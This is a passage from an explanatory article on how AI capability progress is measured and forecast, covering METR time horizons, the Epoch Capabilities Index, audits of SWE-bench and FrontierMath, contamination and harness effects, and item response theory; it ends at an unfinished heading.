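# Measuring progress in AI capabilities and judging forecasts of near-term transformative AI

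## What is measured and what is predicted

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving systems tasks and recording how well they do. Forecasters use the results to estimate when AI might match or overtake people across most intellectual work. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Increasingly they work as agents, using tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one.

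The best-known measurement is a chart from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart as closely as researchers do, and AI companies compete for a high place on it.

According to one current argument, superintelligence may arrive within a year or two because AI can finish about a week of human software work and the length of work it can finish doubles every few months. Both premises trace back to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures of a working week and a doubling every 3.6 months, which it takes from the news site The Information.

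The last part of the claim comes from a different argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's finding that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR thought AI's help with the research was the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, wrote that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The popular claim combines the two arguments, and Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites both in favour of what he calls the superintelligence perspective.

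### Five steps from a score to a consequence

The claim contains five steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Score. A system attempts a set of tasks and the testers work out a number, which may be imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, a model of February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why: the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little to fix an upper limit with.

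2. Ability. Someone reads the number as a statement about what the system can do outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few make the system economise on a limited resource. "AI can finish a week of work" also drops the words "about half the time", since METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

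3. Trend. Someone puts successive models on a chart and extends the line. Starting from 40 hours, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours, or two working years, after two. Williams puts the doubling time since 2019 at roughly seven months, and at that rate the same two years end at about 430 hours, or eleven weeks. The error can run in either direction. Early in 2026 Cotra looked at a trend that implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year; a month after making her forecasts she wrote, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, that they already felt much too conservative.

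4. Threshold. Someone picks a point on the line and names it superintelligence. But a system that completes a two-year programming project half the time is just that, and whether it also surpasses people at law, medicine or running a company is a further claim. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the point with a homelier test: watching a new Hollywood film and discussing the plot sensibly.

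5. Consequence. Someone infers that crossing the threshold will quickly change the world. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, as Williams notes, so the expectation that superintelligence would be faster needs an argument of its own.

The steps are not independent, because a test that misstates ability will often distort the trend as well. If they were independent and each held with a probability of 80%, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. If a step fails, the forecast date loses its support, but superintelligence could still arrive early by a route that no current chart tracks.

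### Capability, performance in use and economic impact

The second step combines several distinct concepts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. A capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, with clear instructions, suitable tools and perhaps several attempts. Performance in use is what the system usually does for its users, whose requests are often vague and whose files are often disorganised. Economic impact is the resulting change in output, prices or employment.

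Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, has found that models can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at real work. It publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single number per model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that rank highest on the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

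That result is weak evidence about economic impact, because a tool can be very valuable without meeting an employee's standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Despite the frequent failures, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the median survey answer was that keeping the best coding agents for three months would be worth giving up 30% of a team's computing power. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and list prices overstate what its researchers' use costs the company, but their stated willingness to give up scarce computing power suggests that they find the agents useful.

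Success rates vary widely around the averages. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that required code for running finished models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in a picture.

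In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the gap between how agents perform on tests and in use. He calculates that, at 80% success, agents manage research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI (after an adjustment in the agents' favour) and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style task lengths are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, but a specialist who knows the material may be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours may take the person who would really do it only one. Removing this full tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which is much smaller but still serious.

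Even good performance in use takes time to show up in the economy. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI systems into the way they work.

### What counts as AGI, superintelligence or transformation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary, and the forecast date depends on the definition. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to match an ordinary professional at most desk work in 2029, match the best specialists at all desk work in 2036, and control robots that can do a plumber's job in 2048. The same expectations would put AGI in 2029 under a loose definition, 2036 under a demanding one, and 2048 under one that also covers physical work.

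Real surveys show something similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It compares this with a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

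Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This is doubtful, since the survey told respondents in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Much of the 69-year gap may therefore come from how people respond to the two wordings, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, however, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

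Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than AGI, so a forecast for one applies to the other only if the forecaster also says how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition specifies the size of the effects but not which abilities produce them. A system that could only invent medicines and materials might qualify, even if it couldn't do a lawyer's job. An AGI might not qualify for years if it cost too much to run or laws kept it out of most workplaces.

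Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's definition requires only that AI accelerate the development of future AI systems, so by that definition the process has begun wherever agents save researchers time. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a stronger version in which AI takes over a large share of the coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner. That model then does even more of the work, which further shortens the wait for the one after it.

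Such a loop can also die down. Cotra explains that each improvement takes more work to discover than the last, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Progress will keep accelerating only if that contribution grows faster than the difficulty, and a single measurement of "twice as fast" cannot establish that it will.

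### Ordinal and interval scales

"Twice as fast" also assumes that the numbers on the chart form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. An ordinal scale shows only which of two things is higher. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since first might beat second by a second and second might beat third by a minute. Chess ratings are designed to be an interval scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against that opponent, whether the two are club players or grandmasters.

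Benchmark percentages can usually be used only to rank systems by ability, not to measure the gaps between them. Going from 90% to 95% may take more improvement than going from 50% to 60% if the last questions are very hard, or less if they are not. So a curve of scores that bends upwards may reflect faster progress or only an uneven spread of difficulty among the questions.

The ECI is designed to have equal steps between points. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of task length at 80% success, so 15 points would mean an eightfold increase. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is with degrees Celsius, so scoring 165 rather than 150 doesn't mean a model is 10% better.

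METR's finding on Anthropic also depends on each point of the index representing the same amount of ability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a point at the top of the index represents less ability than a point lower down, some of that acceleration comes from the scale, and the confidence interval for the slope does not account for that possibility. Hours are equal units of time, but they are a less reliable measure of difficulty, because a ten-hour task might be one long chain of reasoning or ten easy jobs in a row.

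### From the Turing test to the working week

Measures of AI progress have changed several times. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Chess offered a more objective test, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Researchers later relied on exam-style benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models outscored people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Models also mastered each new test too quickly for a long trend to form, so in 2025 METR combined easy and hard task sets and rated every task by how long it takes a human. Its latest update adds tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's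 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, although newer models were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier were "clearly below".

### Who expects what in late 2026

Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues reported that some leaders of the main AI companies expected AGI in one to four years. Cotra notes that by November Anthropic had stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and she thinks it already has. Outsiders can only partly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

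The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out the fast view in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and has since revised its forecasts. Two readers compared the original scenario with evidence from November 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds actual progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz looks at the speed of research at Anthropic and Naam looks at the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google.

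Large surveys of experts give later dates, but the median of 2047 comes from a 2023 survey and is 13 years earlier than the median from the 2022 survey. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

The sceptics doubt different steps in the argument. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects that succeeding half the time is not reliability and that skill at software is not general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, however long the trends continue. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the last step, adoption, and expect AI to spread through the economy at the pace of earlier technologies. Naam accepts that capabilities are impressive but disputes how much of the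 benchmark performance carries over to real work. Williams, who counts himself a sceptic, thinks the strongest of these arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of change but not on its direction. He adds that none is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the people who expect superintelligence soon might be right.

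## How a benchmark works and how its scores mislead

According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which follows a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, a benchmark needs a scoring rule, tasks that represent some more general ability, and a community of researchers who agree to compare systems on those tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to measure progress. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an audit detailed enough for readers to follow the test from start to finish. Someone chooses the tasks, writes a grader, sets up the harness (the software around the model, such as its tools and memory), runs the model and reports a percentage, and mistakes can enter at every stage.

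### Choosing the tasks

The problems in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Users report bugs or request features on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, and a programmer then submits a code change to resolve the report or request. Each problem pairs one report or request with the change that resolved it. The model sees only the report or request and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write its own change.

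This is an easy way to get hundreds of real problems, but the reports are often incomplete because the people involved worked out the details in conversation. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many problems that a good programmer could not have solved from the text alone. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

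The review did not address contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. The projects are public, and many AI companies train on public code. OpenAI first noticed the effect in its own GPT-5.2. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software introduced it.

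OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question three models from different companies about each task over 15 turns and find out what they had memorized. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the official fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. All three models had clearly been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI also found that models did better on problems they had been trained on, but it gives no estimate of how many points this added to any model's score.

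### Writing the grader

SWE-bench grades a model's code by running tests hidden from the model. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function,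 but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

OpenAI advised everyone to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Engineers working separately, five to a task, put the number at 249. Besides tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements, they found misleading descriptions and tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

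OpenAI is not a neutral judge of coding tests. In September 2026 its leading model trailed one of Anthropic's on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### How broken tasks distort a score

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the leading model would have been failing about 3% of the sound problems, though it failed about 19% of the full set.

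Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Suppose model A passes 31 of the flawed tasks because it has memorized the official fixes, while model B has memorized none of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, of 500 | 400 (80%) | 380 (76%) |
| Flawed tasks passed from memory | 31 | 0 |
| Sound tasks passed, of 418 | 369 (88%) | 380 (91%) |

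Model A leads by four points on the published score, but model B is the better programmer.

If the 249 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the engineers rejected were all impossible to pass, no model could score above 66%, yet the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of the rejected tasks. Loose tests were the most common complaint for only about 69 tasks, so they cannot explain all of these passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement, or the engineers may have been too strict. It is impossible to tell whether a raw score is too high or too low without looking at individual tasks.

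### Wrong answers in the answer key

Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination, but fewer outsiders can then spot mistakes. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, is mostly secret. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. A program compares the model's answer with the recorded answer.

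In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 147 problems, or 42% of the original 350, with 135 corrected and 12 removed in June.

These errors had probably affected earlier judgments of what AI could do. In October 2025 Epoch reported that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that less than 70% were within their reach. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so some of the problems that seemed too hard for AI were probably faulty. But the unsolved 43% and the faulty 42% need not be the same problems, and some errors may have been harmless.

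### The harness and the run

A language model cannot open or edit files by itself, so the harness gives it tools to do so, along with instructions and limits on how long it may work. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moves the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Both effects are larger than the six-point rise in the best score over the six months before OpenAI's audit.

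Testers therefore have to choose between giving every model the same harness, which makes the comparison fair, and giving each model the best harness available, which comes closer to measuring its capability. A chart that mixes results from the two methods is neither a fair comparison nor a good measure of capability.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, expresses the difficulty as an equation. Leaving out some subscripts, it reads

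*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is the score, *θ* the model's ability, *p* the procedure (including the harness), *r* the computing budget for the run, *j* the grader and *ε* chance error. The function *h* is specific to one version of one benchmark. A rise in *Y* shows a rise in *θ* only if everything else stays the same, and often it does not. For example, Epoch substantially upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a model tested before then must be rerun before its score can be safely compared with later ones.

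Even the number of tasks varies. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for o3 because of technical trouble, and Epoch runs 484. Outside testers also depend on the companies that host a model online. Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests, and that this happened more with new models than with established ones. The first independent scores of an open model may therefore be too low when most people are looking at them.

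Chance also affects scores. GPQA Diamond, a popular science benchmark, has only 198 questions. Epoch tried different prompts and settings with one model and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. For a model that gets 77% of 198 questions right, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs roughly six points either way. With 500 tasks and a score of 80%, the interval is still about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two models question by question reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

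### Choosing which scores to publish

AI companies choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

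This makes it easy to look like the leader. If two companies run equally good models on the same ten tests, each model might score higher on five by luck, and each company could truthfully publish only the five its model won. Baack and colleagues studied announcements and left out the longer technical documents, so a result missing from their data may still be public, though most readers see only the announcement.

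The developers also disagree about what the tests measure. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Some cases go beyond selection. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath and that both organisations kept this secret until OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Epoch now discloses the funding and says that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

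### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, came close to saturation within a year. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In June 2026, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, or about 36 of the 41 problems that Epoch still keeps private.

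The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed seven in between. But these changes explain little of the rise. A score of 5% on 50 problems is two or three correct answers, and even if all of them were among the 31 problems Epoch left unchanged, the success rate on those would have been only about 8%.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems cannot explain the rise either, because Anthropic, which developed Claude Fable 5, had no such access. Evidence from outside the test also suggests that ability on problems of this kind really did increase a great deal. Epoch found that the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

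A saturated test cannot measure further progress. Two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder problems. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the mathematics specialist Greg Burnham counts GPQA as clearly saturated and argues that it no longer works to build benchmarks from text-only questions that a computer can grade and a human expert can solve in a few hours. He recommends dropping at least one of these restrictions. Epoch has done so with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026 but whose proofs a computer can check. Harder tests like this make it possible to compare models again, but their scores start near zero and do not continue those of the older tests.

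### Whether a test measures the ability it names

A benchmark with perfect questions and accurate grading can still mislead readers about what a model can do if its construct validity is low. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which no one can observe directly. Raji and colleagues raised a similar concern about AI in 2021, objecting that researchers treated a few benchmarks as milestones toward general intelligence when the abilities in question were poorly defined.

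For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences to find out how common the problem is. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Most (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

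Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample ends in 2024, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern. Bean and colleagues give an example of how an unrepresentative set of questions can mislead. Mathematics competitions that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on such questions will not predict how it handles large numbers, which are hard for language models.

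In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are labelled with. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. A shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared ability label did, in a subset of tests where the researchers could compare the two. Rankings were especially similar among tests in which another AI graded free-form answers.

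Part of this may be because good models are better at nearly everything, which would make any two tests rank them similarly. Desai and colleagues did not control for such a general ability, so their results are stronger evidence against reading a score as a measure of one specific skill than against reading it as a rough measure of overall quality.

BetterBench, a project that Anka Reuel of Stanford describes in her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), sets out 46 good practices for designing, implementing, documenting and maintaining a benchmark. When Reuel and her colleagues scored popular benchmarks against the list, quality varied widely, and almost none separated real differences from noise. Reuel also objects to Anthropic presenting an 87% score on GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in three sciences, and a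 model can choose the right option without the kind of reasoning that a research paper requires.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified supports a fairly narrow claim, that the model can often write a change that passes hidden tests in 12 well-known Python projects. The broader claim that it can do software engineering needs further evidence, for instance that it can decide what to build.

### What benchmarks are good for

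Benchmarks have served machine learning well for decades despite such faults. Developers may train their models however they like, and everyone compares the results on questions held back from training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits this competition with driving the field's progress. The exact percentage hardly matters for that purpose, as long as the better model scores higher.

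Model rankings often hold up even when the test contains errors. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch's posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. An error in the answer key lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Contamination can distort a ranking more, because one model may have memorized far more of the test than another.

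AI is also making faults in benchmarks easier to find. It helped with both the FrontierMath review and OpenAI's second audit, which found problems that would once have taken human reviewers a long effort to uncover. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model releases, so it starts with the tests that companies rely on most.

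A forecast needs the pace of progress as well as the correct order, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that percentages are a poor guide to pace. In the six months before OpenAI's first audit, for example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That cut failures by about a quarter and looked like a slowdown. But if the 82 flawed problems were impossible and the rest were sound, those scores correspond to solving about 90% and 97% of the solvable problems, and failures on those problems fell by more than two thirds.

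## Combining many tests into one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single one can track AI progress over a longer period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both have scored 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. Older tests are already saturated. Analysts therefore combine old and new tests into one scale to cover many years.

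### Item response theory

The usual tool for this is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Psychologists and exam designers developed it for people. In a common version, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the difficulty of the test and *a* its slope. Only the gap between *C* and *D* matters, not their separate values. At a gap of 0 the exponential equals 1 and the chance of success is 1/2, or 50%. With *a* = 1, a gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.14), or 88%. A third unit adds only seven more percentage points. The curve flattens towards 100%, which is how the formula represents saturation.

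The slope determines how quickly a test goes from too hard to too easy. A model one unit above the test's difficulty scores 95% if *a* = 3 but 62% if *a* = 0.5. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the difference with a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level and useless elsewhere. If their difficulty varies a lot, the test works over a wide range but has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisier.

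The method can compare models that have taken mostly different tests. Suppose an easy, a medium and a hard test all have a slope of 1. An old model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the medium one. This puts it two units above the easy test and one below the medium test, so the medium test is three units harder than the easy one. A new model scores 73% on the medium test and 50% on the hard one, so it is one unit above the medium test and level with the hard one. The new model is therefore two units above the old one, even though they share only one test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are 98% for the new model on the easy test and 12% for the old model on the hard test.

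### How Epoch builds its index

Ho and colleagues used this method to develop the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Real scores never fit as neatly as the example's, so a program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

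The index treats each benchmark's average score as a single result, whereas standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions. Those answers are often unavailable, so using averages lets Epoch include many more tests. But it also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even though the models had answered the same questions.

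The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary as well. Adding 5 to every *C* and *D* doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a language test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

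The current index uses Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Some results come from the models' developers, who may have published only the flattering ones. Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. Because the program fits all the results together, a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others.

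A single score for each model predicts its benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch's Greg Burnham found that a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", captures much of what the general score leaves out. Models score high on it if they are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

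Anthropic built its own version of the index, the AECI, by starting from Epoch's method and adding its own tests. A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, traces the AECI to Anthropic's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable. Anthropic can include tests that no competitor has seen, but outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

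### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

Epoch AI lists these scores for some of the models that led the index when they came out, using data from 1 September 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty range because they define the scale.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
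| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The long-run rise is much larger than the uncertainty, but the order of the top models is unclear. GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are all within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, and the interval for each of the four is more than five points wide.

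### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Its later analysis separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from other models. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this step improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

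The 6-point average combines a slow period with a faster one. The best score among these older-style models rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release and by 10 points in the next 11 months. Reasoning models therefore probably don't explain the whole speed-up, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

Ho and colleagues used a program to find the date on which the trend changed most. It identified April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required to count as a detected acceleration. When they ran the same search on artificial data in which progress never accelerated, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Their result is a reason to look further, but it isn't strong evidence of acceleration by itself.

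Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing because it compared several possible curves by how well they predicted later results not used to fit them. It found an acceleration in the ECI, in METR's task lengths and in an index of mathematics tests, but not in a fourth measure, the programming benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

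The three measures that agree are only partly independent. The mathematics index reuses tests that are also in the ECI, and all three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. AI companies have concentrated their training on such problems, and Epoch cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

The choice of tests could also produce part of the effect. Designers want benchmarks that can distinguish between the latest models, and many recent benchmarks involve long problems in mathematics and code. As these tests are added, the index increasingly measures the strengths of reasoning models. It could then accelerate even if average progress across all kinds of work had been steady.

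### Why the scale has no natural units

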